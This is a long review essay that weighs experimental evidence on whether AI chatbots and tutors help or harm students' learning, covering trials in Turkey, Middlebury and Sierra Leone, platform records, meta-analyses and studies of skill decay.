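*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known trial, run at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the sessions. A teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked through a set of practice problems, closed their books and laptops, and took an exam in which every problem resembled one they had practised. In one 11th-grade session, students practised finding a line parallel to another line, and the exam asked for a perpendicular one. Both the practice and the exam counted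 towards their grades, so students had a reason to get the practice problems right by any means.

The classes differed only in what students could use while practising. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. "GPT Base" classes also had laptops with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in a chat window much like ChatGPT's. "GPT Tutor" classes had the same window, but GPT-4 had hidden instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Those instructions also contained the correct answer and the mistakes teachers expected students to make.

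| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) | Exam gap from control (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 | |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −0.01 |

(The scores for the GPT groups are the control average plus the difference that Bastani and colleagues estimated after allowing for students' earlier grades, their teachers and a few other factors.)

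Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. The exam loss was 5.4 points out of 100, which looks large as a percentage because the control group averaged only 32. Students whose grades the year before were one SD higher scored almost 15 points higher on the exam, so the loss from practising with GPT Base was a little more than a third of that difference. The simple comparison of averages that Bastani and colleagues had planned in advance gives a smaller loss of 3.5 points, or about 0.13 SD.

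GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than the control group, who had practised with only books and notes. The GPT Tutor students thought they had done better. The GPT Base students did worse than the control group but rated their learning and exam performance about the same as that group did. A teacher judging by practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were helping, and asking the students would not have revealed the harm from GPT Base.

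Bastani and colleagues did not test students on each topic before the session, so the trial can't show whether anyone lost a skill. Students more likely missed out on learning, because those who average 32 out of 100 after a lesson and a practice session have little skill to lose.

### Why the analysis covers 839 students

Bastani and colleagues' main results come from 839 students, though they write of nearly a thousand. The main analysis leaves out everyone who didn't complete a background survey, as well as 104 of the 943 students who did, because they were in honours classes. The school fills its ordinary classes at random, so assigning whole classes to the three groups should have put similar students in each. It doesn't fill its honours classes that way.

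The exclusions don't seem to have created the loss, though dropping people from a trial can distort the result. The chatbots might even have influenced who completed the survey, because students filled it in at different times during the term. But the estimated loss rises from 5.4 points to 6.4 with the honours classes included, and to 6.9 with the students who skipped the survey.

A more important limit is that the study had only about fifty classes. Students in the same class share a teacher and may help each other, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 students from different classes would. The loss from GPT Base could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 10.

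### Copied answers and wrong answers

When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic mistake in 8%. The students might have done badly in the exam because GPT Base had taught them wrong methods.

If so, they should have lost the most on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Students' practice scores did fall sharply on those problems, but their exam losses were not clearly larger where GPT-4 had used a wrong method. Many students seem to have copied the answers without reading the reasoning closely enough for it to mislead them. Consistent with this, around half or more of the GPT Base students' opening messages in each session either asked for the answer or just pasted in the question.

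By the fourth session, GPT Tutor users most often began by sending an attempted answer for GPT-4 to check. This is an example of *scaffolding*, in which a tool supports work the person still does, whereas copying from GPT Base is *substitution*, in which the tool does the work instead.

We can't prove from this trial that the hints protected learning, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions. But the hints are the more likely reason, since wrong methods weren't clearly linked to exam losses. Students who used GPT Tutor only avoided a loss, whereas other trials have found gains. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), access to an AI tutor raised university students' test scores by 0.23 standard deviations.

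Chatbots have also become much better at mathematics since 2023. A student using GPT Base today would probably get much higher practice scores and have less reason to check the answers, so the exam loss might be larger than in Turkey. But a student who reads the solutions would now be reading correct ones.

### Fractions after the chatbot disappears

People who get used to instant answers may also give up sooner when they work without help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States.

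The first experiment had 15 fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI / control) | Skipped alone (AI / control) | Gap in solving (SD) |
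|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| 2: fractions, corrected | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The first result is unreliable because of whom Liu and colleagues excluded. Besides those who failed an attention check, they removed anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. In the control group, this removed people who couldn't do fractions, but in the AI group such people could pass by copying. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 control participants (26%) but only 6 of the 191 with AI (3%), which left the control group with fewer weak members. If everyone they excluded would have failed all three final problems, which is an extreme assumption, both full groups would have averaged about 55%, so the exclusions could account for the whole gap.

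Liu and colleagues corrected the problem in the second experiment. They gave everyone three easy fraction problems before anyone had AI, and excluded people who failed all three. This time they excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples, then took it away for the final problems, so that both groups saw the screen change.

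These corrections shrank the gap in solving from 17 percentage points to 6, which was still unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who had solved all three easy problems at the start, the gap was 7 points. The difference in skipping, 10% compared with 7%, could easily have been due to chance.

Two details of the second experiment may have widened the gap slightly. The instructions encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, so some of the AI group may have had no pen ready when they lost access to the chatbot. Also, one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice phase. People who had worked it out themselves a few minutes earlier may have remembered the method or even the answer.

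The third experiment used reading questions of the kind found on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each had two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video-game tournaments are a sport, and asked how one author would respond to the other. After five questions with or without GPT-5, everyone answered three alone. The AI group answered fewer correctly and skipped more. (Liu and colleagues counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.)

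Giving up explains part of the lower scores, because a skipped fraction problem counted as wrong. But even if the AI group had solved every extra problem it skipped, about half of the gap would remain in both fraction experiments. The evidence that AI made people less persistent is weaker than the evidence that it lowered their scores. The difference in skipping was clear in the flawed first experiment and the small third one, but not in the second, the largest. People who skip a fraction problem in an online study that pays them anyway might still persist in an exam that matters to them.

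### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot.

| How people used the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no AI available) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

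People chose how to use the chatbot, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. Those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions or worse at them. The groups had similar scores on three easy problems at the start, but this is only slight evidence against that explanation, because so few easy problems can't measure ability or motivation well.

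The 37 people who had access to the AI but didn't use it practised alone, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the final problems compared with the control group's 77%. Their higher score can hardly have come from help they never used. More likely, people who turn down AI answers tend to be better at fractions or more determined. If so, those who asked for every answer may have been worse at fractions or less determined than average.

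Liu and colleagues also report that people who asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start. The drop could reflect lost skill or simply harder problems, since each starting problem took one step and two of the three final problems took two or more. The control group's score stayed level despite the harder problems, which suggests that its members had improved with practice. The answer-seekers' drop therefore fits forgone learning at least as well as it fits skill loss.

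Bastani and colleagues provide better evidence on hints because they decided which classes got the hint-giving chatbot, so students couldn't choose whether to receive answers or hints.

### Learning less, or being thrown off

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot and say they don't know whether the deficit would last for hours or days. Someone who has just had a dozen problems solved in seconds may find the next one slow and annoying. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. This effect could lower people's scores for ten minutes without affecting what they know the next morning.

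Disruption seems especially likely in the reading experiment. Five practice questions can't teach adults much about reading, so missing that practice seems unlikely to produce a gap of 0.42 SD, although the control group may have learned to handle the questions' shared format. Missed practice is a more plausible explanation with fractions. An adult who hasn't divided one fraction by another since school may need only a few attempts to remember to flip the second one.

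The Turkish exam also came straight after practice, but the disruption of losing the chatbot explains its result less well. GPT Tutor helped students score more than twice as high as the control group in practice, and they still matched the control group when they lost it for the exam. Losing a chatbot is therefore not enough to cause a deficit, although losing one that supplies finished answers might be more disruptive.

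A later test can separate disruption from learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes tested students without AI both immediately and a week later. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates learning about artificial intelligence to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and gave them a surprise test after 45 days. The ChatGPT users averaged 57.5%, compared with 68.5% for the others.

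Nobody taking that test had just lost access to a chatbot, so disruption can't explain the gap of 11 percentage points. Roediger and Karpicke found a similar gap of 14 points between students who had reread a passage a week earlier and students who had practised recalling it. The ChatGPT users may have missed the same kind of practice. But most students revise before an exam, and a surprise test can't show whether the ChatGPT users could have caught up with an evening's revision.

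### Word problems since ChatGPT

Experiments with a few hundred people can't show whether students in general have changed how they study. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers had to infer who did.

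They did this by comparing two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but it is much harder to do this with a problem that requires reading a graph and moving points on the screen. If students use AI, the time they spend on word problems should fall relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If students have merely become lazier or the platform faster, both times should fall together. The researchers expressed this comparison as

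log(time) = topic effect + quarter effect + *β* × *W* × *T*

Here *W* is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and *T* is the number of quarters (three-month periods) since ChatGPT's release. The topic effect accounts for differences in how long topics take, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that changed the time spent on all problems at once. The number *β* measures how much the gap between word and graph problems changed each quarter.

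For college students, *β* was −0.0284. Because the formula uses logarithms, this means the time fell by 2.8% a quarter (e^(−0.0284) ≈ 0.972). Over eleven quarters the fall compounds to about 27%, so a word problem that would have taken ten minutes took a little over seven. The fall was 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5 (ages ten and eleven).

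The 27% is the estimated fall by the end of the period, assuming the change grew steadily. When Rismanchian and colleagues instead assumed a single drop that stayed the same size, they got 10% for college students. The direction of the change is more certain, because students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems before ChatGPT appeared.

The researchers then checked whether students had become quicker at word problems. Many American colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in mathematics courses, and some supervise it while others let students take it at home. The time spent on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests but didn't change in supervised ones. If students had become faster, they should have been faster in both settings, so AI use is a much better explanation for the drop.

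Rismanchian and colleagues measured learning with a small set of questions that the placement test includes at random. The software chooses most of the other questions based on how well the student is doing, which would have biased the comparison. Students typically take the test, practise on the platform and then retake it, and the researchers analysed the second attempt. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters, which would lower a success rate of 60% to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

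The evidence of lost knowledge is much weaker than the evidence of lost study time. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the fall in the odds of a correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The study times and test answers also came from different groups of students, so nobody knows whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got questions wrong.

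Rismanchian and colleagues argue that they can identify no explanation other than AI for scores falling under supervision and rising without it. But the two changes could have different causes. Using a chatbot during an unsupervised test will raise students' scores whether or not their learning has changed. The decline under supervision could come from something else that affects word problems more than graphs, such as weaker reading. Students who took the test in 2024 had spent part of their school years in the pandemic. The researchers repeated their analysis without the pandemic quarters and got nearly the same result, but many students whose schooling the pandemic disrupted took the test years later and so remained in the analysis.

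Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The fifth, Rismanchian, told FutureEd, an education think tank, that the same thing "might be going on in writing, science, everything". That is possible, but the ALEKS records cover only mathematics.

### Less time, or less learned per minute

Students who practise with AI could learn less because they spend less time practising or because they learn less per minute. Suppose a student without AI practises for 60 minutes and gains 0.5 points of skill a minute, for a total of 30 points. A student with AI finishes in 40 minutes and gains 0.3 points a minute, for a total of 12. At the first student's rate, 40 minutes of practice would have produced 20 points, so 10 of the 18 points lost come from the shorter session and 8 from slower learning.

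The distinction matters because saved time has other uses. A student who learns as much per minute as before but stops early could use the other 20 minutes for history or more mathematics, while one who learns less per minute can't recover the loss as easily. In the picture-copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, people who knew a test was coming largely made up for offloading by using the time it saved.

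The Turkish trial comes closest to separating the two causes, because every class had a practice period in the same kind of session. Students may still have finished early and sat idle, and the researchers have no record of how long the control group worked. GPT Base students averaged 15.5 minutes between their first and last messages to the chatbot, and GPT Tutor students averaged about two minutes, or 13%, longer. Even if students owed their entire exam score to that time, 13% more of it would have added only about 3.5 points to the GPT Base score, and GPT Tutor students scored 5 points higher. They probably also learned more per minute, though the time between messages is a rough measure of effort.

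Liu and colleagues don't report how long each group spent practising. People who typed "answer?" presumably finished sooner, but it's unclear how much of their deficit came from practising for less time. Barcaui's result has the same problem. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory, new research suggests*, writes that the findings suggest AI tools can speed up initial learning. If the ChatGPT users stopped studying earlier, some of the gap after 45 days may reflect less study time rather than less effective study.

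Rismanchian and colleagues measured time directly, but an average can hide very different habits. Suppose students used to spend ten minutes on every word problem, and now copy 14% of the answers in one minute each and work on the rest as before. Because the researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times a lot of weight, this change alone would produce a fall of about 27%. The fall therefore doesn't mean that a typical student studies 27% less. If copying explains the fall, students would be learning almost nothing from the copied problems and as much as ever from the rest.

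Comparing fast and slow students wouldn't settle the matter either. If the students who finished their homework fastest lost the most marks in exams, spending less time could explain the result, but copying could explain it equally well, because a student who pastes in an answer finishes sooner and learns less from each minute. Fast finishers might also have been less interested in the subject from the start.

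Researchers could separate the effect of practising for less time from the effect of learning less per minute by having everyone practise for the same number of minutes and giving AI users more problems whenever they finished early. If the AI users still did worse a week later, they must have learned less per minute. If they caught up, students could avoid the loss by spending the time they save on more practice, though many of them presumably used the chatbot so they could practise less.

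## When AI help improves learning

The best evidence against a general trade-off comes from Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Each of the 211 undergraduates in the experiment, at Middlebury College in the United States, had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic. Students who could use a chatbot learned more than those who couldn't, and they seem to have kept some of that lead a week later.

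### Thirty-five minutes of study

Each student got one of three topics at random: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Everyone had an introductory text and the web, and had to write an essay of about 500 words during the session. Contractor and Reyes randomly chose the computer labs where students could also use ChatGPT or other AI tools. All the students then took a five-question test alone. About a week later, they returned for an unannounced ten-question test and second essay, which they also did alone.

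On the first test, the control group answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later, the control group averaged 50.0% and the gap was 3.9 points (0.21 SD). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5% threshold. The AI group's second essays also scored 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty.

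Cheating explains part of the first gap. The tests were closed-book, but about 11% of the AI group later admitted using unauthorised resources on the first one, compared with 1% of the control group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule violations account for 17% to 22% of the gap. When they excluded everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the gap fell further, to 0.15 SD. They found no violations in the second session, so the later result is less likely to be distorted by cheating, though it is less certain.

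Both groups studied for about 33 minutes, so the AI group must have learned more per minute. The AI group spent roughly two minutes less on writing and used most of the saved time for reading and searching.

At home, a student who finishes early can stop. Between the test before studying and the test straight after it, the control group improved by about 26 percentage points and the AI group by about 33. If learning were proportional to time, students with AI could cut their study time by about 22% before they learned less than students without it. Rismanchian and colleagues estimated a larger fall in time, 27%, for college students' word problems. These figures come from different subjects, and learning is only roughly proportional to time, but a gain in learning per minute could easily disappear in ordinary homework. Contractor and Reyes also warn against concluding that widespread use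 of AI will raise learning overall.

Students who had not been allowed to use AI overestimated how much it would have helped them. They guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the estimated effect of 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the estimate.

### Explanations and ready-made essays

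A research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and noted whether it had worked with them, for example by explaining a concept, or had done the work for them. This distinction is close to the one between scaffolding and substitution. The table shows how many standard deviations each group scored above or below the whole control group.

| How students used ChatGPT | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay written with AI | Essay written alone, a week later |
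|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For explanations and feedback | 46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| For both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| To write for them | 7 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays, but they lost that advantage completely when they wrote alone. Their lead on the test also disappeared. There were only seven students, so the later deficits could easily be due to chance, though the fall in essay quality probably wasn't.

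Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. Before studying, the seven who had ChatGPT write for them answered 43% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for those who used it for explanations, so they didn't start out behind. But they seem to have spent about 15% less time on the task, which could also have reduced how much they learned. The categories are also uncertain, because when Contractor and Reyes had an AI model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in the first group instead of seven.

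### Why the same tool can help or harm

Contractor and Reyes propose a model in which AI can improve learning. Although AI leaves people a smaller share of the work to learn from, it may also make that remaining work more productive.

In the model, a student divides effort between reading, *r*, and writing, *w*. Both produce knowledge, and the quality of the essay depends on the writing and on what the student knows. With every constant set to 1, as in the researchers' own illustration, this gives

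knowledge = *r* + *w*

essay quality = *w* + knowledge

The student cares about both but dislikes effort, and so chooses *r* and *w* to make the following as large as possible:

knowledge + essay quality − (*r*² + *w*²)/2

Because of the squares, each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. Without AI, the best choice is *r* = 2 and *w* = 3, which produces 5 units of knowledge.

Now suppose the student uses AI as a tutor, and each unit of reading produces 1.5 units of knowledge instead of 1. This makes reading more worthwhile, so the student raises *r* to 3. Knowledge rises to 1.5 × 3 + 3 = 7.5, because the student learns more from each unit of reading and also reads more.

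If AI writes the essay instead, the student's reading and writing can no longer improve it, so the only remaining reason to work is to gain knowledge. The student's best choice falls to *r* = 1 and *w* = 1 (the student might still take notes), and knowledge falls to 2.

| Use of AI | Reading effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tutor only | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Writes the essay only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
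| Tutor, and writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

A student who uses AI both for tutoring and to write the essay ends up with 3.25 units of knowledge, 1.75 fewer than without AI. Tutoring alone would have added 2.5 units. Delegating the essay reduces knowledge by 3 units, and it also reduces the gain from tutoring by 1.25 because the student has less reason to read. With these numbers, a student who delegates the essay would learn as much as one without AI only if AI at least doubled what each unit of reading teaches.

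The model also helps explain why students might delegate even when the AI writes badly. A student with the AI tutor could write an essay of quality 10.5, but would rather hand in an AI essay of any quality above about 7.4 because it saves so much effort. Students who care more about knowledge are less willing to make that trade.

In the model, AI can raise or lower learning, depending on how much tutoring helps and how many students delegate. At Middlebury, the gain from tutoring apparently outweighed the loss from delegation. This may be partly because students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays, which gave them a direct reason to learn. But the Turkish students also had a reason to learn, since their exams counted towards their grades, and many still asked GPT-4 for the answers.

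### Fourteen other experiments

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomized experiments in which students who had used AI and students who hadn't all took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This average is a much better guide to learning than one that includes tests taken with AI, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI generally harms learning.

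The individual results vary too much to predict from the average how AI will affect a particular class. They range from a loss of 0.19 SD with the unrestricted chatbot in Turkey to a gain of 0.86 SD among undergraduates who reviewed construction engineering with AI and structured prompts. The biggest gains come from small studies. Three experiments with 70 to 187 students found gains of more than 0.5 SD, while the four largest, with 572 to 1,423 students, had effects between −0.19 and 0.26 SD. Small studies often produce extreme results, and researchers may be less likely to publish the disappointing ones, so the true average could be lower than 0.19 SD.

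The largest of the 14 studies took place in Sierra Leone, where researchers from Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms either to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Pupils who had used it scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI. Eight weeks of ordinary lessons are a better test of schooling than one laboratory session, but these pupils used AI under a teacher's supervision, unlike students who use a chatbot alone to meet a deadline.

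### Steering people away from ready-made answers

Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that tested whether the way people use AI affects what they learn. Each randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, learners scored higher on later tests when researchers had steered them towards scaffolding. The gains were 0.78 SD from the structured prompts in construction engineering, 0.22 SD from written guidance in an experiment by Gallegos, 0.18 SD from the hint-giving tutor in Turkey, and 0.13 to 0.14 SD from making pupils take notes while they used AI.

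The other two experiments found no benefit to learning. Bassner and colleagues gave programming students in Munich either ordinary ChatGPT or a tutor designed to guide them. Both groups did better on the exercise than the control group, but neither learned more. At the University of Nottingham, Franco and colleagues gave some students written advice on using ChatGPT to learn Esperanto. Those students pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT but didn't do better in the exam. Since written guidance worked in one experiment and failed in another, a school can't count on it to keep students from substituting AI for their own work.

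All six comparisons are between groups that both had AI, so a gain doesn't mean that learners did better than they would have without it. Students who used the Turkish hint-giving tutor did only as well as the control group. The structured prompts helped much more. Students who had AI without them learned about as much as students who had only lecture slides, so the gain from the prompts was also roughly a gain over learning without AI.

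It isn't clear that students should always have to work alone first, either. In the Berlin trial by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, students who had an AI tutor throughout the session scored 0.34 SD higher than students with only the textbook. Those who had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher, a gain that could be due to chance. Students may have needed help most while first reading the text.

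Hints can also go on for too long. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,260 sessions in which chemistry students planned solutions with a tutor instructed never to solve the problem. With each further turn a student spent stuck, the odds of a correct reply on the next turn fell by about 13%. When one of the tutor's scripted questions had failed, asking it again led to a correct reply 28% of the time, compared with 40% when the tutor addressed the student's error instead.

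These are records of conversations, so the tutor may have repeated its questions to the students who were most confused. Ahtisham and colleagues measured only whether students recovered during the session. But the pattern fits the older finding that beginners often learn more from worked examples than from struggling with problems. A tutor that never explains a step may keep students working without teaching them much.

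### AI designed by the people who teach the course

In the largest trial so far, instructors decided what kind of help their students needed. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analytics and optimization. The team is different from the one behind the Othello experiment, but it includes Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial.

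The researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce their AI tools immediately and which would wait a term. They then compared how exam scores in the two groups changed from earlier years. For example, if the average rose from 70 to 75 in classes with the new tools and from 71 to 73 in the others, the estimated effect would be 3 points. This method removes the effect of differences in course difficulty and of any trend shared by both groups.

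Students in classes with the new tools scored 0.32 SD higher (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The exams were mostly supervised and on paper, and the analysis excluded classes that allowed AI during exams, so the result measures what students could do alone. Students used the tools for a whole term, so a brief novelty effect is unlikely to explain the gain. Li and colleagues found no clear change in student engagement or course satisfaction.

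The trial can't show which tools worked. Instructors created 33 types, including coaches that asked questions, practice tutors, business simulations and role-plays with imaginary clients. A typical class used several, serving three different teaching purposes on average, so if a class improved, any of its tools could have been responsible. Comparing classes with different tools would require many classes of each kind, but the main analysis of learning had only 44 class-terms (one class taught for one term) during the experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the statistical power to distinguish the effects of different designs.

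The researchers suggest that the trial succeeded because instructors designed the AI for their own students instead of accepting a standard tool. That is plausible, but no class used a standard tool for comparison, and the Sierra Leone trial found a gain with one. Instructors who spend weeks building exercises may also teach better for reasons that have little to do with AI. The instructors in this trial had technical support and a place to share ideas, and the researchers didn't give the waiting classes a similar programme without AI.

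Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ChatGPT at home, so the result probably shows the benefit of adding well-planned AI when students already have chatbots. Most universities now face that choice. The result doesn't show whether students would have learned more or less if chatbots didn't exist.

Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, which fits the case for scaffolding. This didn't always work. One instructor changed a tool's instructions several times and still couldn't stop it from answering the discussion questions.

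### Better than what?

Several prominent trials compare AI with another form of teaching. They can show that AI is a good substitute for a class or a human tutor, but they provide less evidence about the trade-off, which concerns what people would have learned by working without the tool.

In a crossover trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), each physics undergraduate learned both with a specially designed AI tutor and in active-learning classes, where students solve problems and discuss them instead of mainly listening. Students learned more in the short term with the tutor, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026). Active learning is a demanding comparison, since it usually works better than lectures. But students could choose how long to spend with the tutor, and because Kestin and colleagues measured immediate gains, the result doesn't show whether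 the advantage lasted.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a study of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in the UK, run by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi. When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, the platform offered either a hint written in advance or an online chat with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In the others, LearnLM, an AI model trained for teaching, drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one before sending it.

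| Help after a mistake | Correct on second attempt at the same question | Correct on first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because pupils answered a new question before getting any help with it. Pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those with human tutors, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. LearnLM's advantage over hints was clearer. Every pupil got some help, so the trial can't show whether they learned more from LearnLM than they would have by working out their mistakes alone.

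The LearnLM study also didn't test an AI tutor working alone. Human tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Their most common reason for editing a message was that LearnLM kept questioning a pupil who was losing patience.

A larger experiment left the AI tutors unsupervised. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated educational videos between two practice tests for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. On the second test, which everyone took alone, people tutored by AI improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and by about as much as those with human tutors. The videos taught nothing about the GRE, so the first result shows that AI tutoring works better than not studying.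 An hour of practice with a textbook would have been a harder and more relevant comparison.

### Averages that hide the difference

Meta-analyses of AI in education often report much larger gains, but some, like the one by Deng and colleagues, mix tests that students took alone with tests they took while using AI. Suppose students score 0.8 SD higher in five studies where they keep the chatbot during the test, and 0.1 SD lower in five where it is taken away. The average is a gain of 0.35 SD, even though students did worse in every unaided test.

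Errors can make such averages even less reliable. In 2025, Wang and Fan reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations. Their paper, which combined 51 studies according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, became one of the most cited on the subject. Six days after the paper appeared, other researchers published a reanalysis showing signs of substantial publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. A separate critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, reported many mistakes in the data Wang and Fan took from the original studies. The editors retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, so its figure is not reliable evidence that ChatGPT improves learning.

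In *LLAMA LIMA*, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) cite an audit by O'Neill that found serious faults in all 14 of the peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education it examined. Their own meta-analysis covers mathematics, and they update it every two months to add new studies and remove unreliable ones. The November 2026 version combines 37 studies with 6,061 participants and shows an average gain of 0.52 SD, with an interval of 0.32 to 0.72.

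That estimate is more trustworthy than Wang and Fan's, but it doesn't directly measure unaided learning. To be included, studies needed a control group that didn't use generative AI and a measure of mathematics performance, but they could let students use AI during the test. Only three of the 37 studies tested students after a delay, and 17 didn't assign students or classes at random. The average gain was 0.35 SD in the 12 studies that randomly assigned individual students.

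Strohmaier and colleagues also found that the benefit depended heavily on whether AI was added to a teacher or replaced one. The average gain was 0.68 SD when both groups had a teacher and one also had AI. When AI replaced the teacher, the average gain was 0.09 SD, with an interval from a loss of 0.35 to a gain of 0.52.

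## Skills at work after tools take over tasks

Most students in the AI trials had little skill in the subject to lose, so the main risk was that they would learn less. A doctor who has examined patients for twenty years may lose existing skill if AI takes over part of the examination. The best-known studies of pilots and doctors can't prove such a loss, because neither has a control group and the pilot study also lacks earlier scores.

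### How fast skills fade without practice

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from studies that tested people after they learned a skill and again after a period without practice. On average, scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations, or about 14 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Time without practice | Results pooled | Average loss (SD) |
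|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

People lost more skill after a two-week break than after a two-month one, probably because the studies with different gaps also tested different skills. Half of the results come from breaks of a week or less, and 88% of the data come from laboratory studies. The table is good evidence that skills fade, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much a surgeon would forget in a year.

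Arthur and colleagues' summary gives a fall in performance of 1.4 SD after more than a year, which would leave the average person below about 92% of people who had just finished training. They also write that people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, but they seem to have misread the percentile as a share of performance, which makes the loss sound small.

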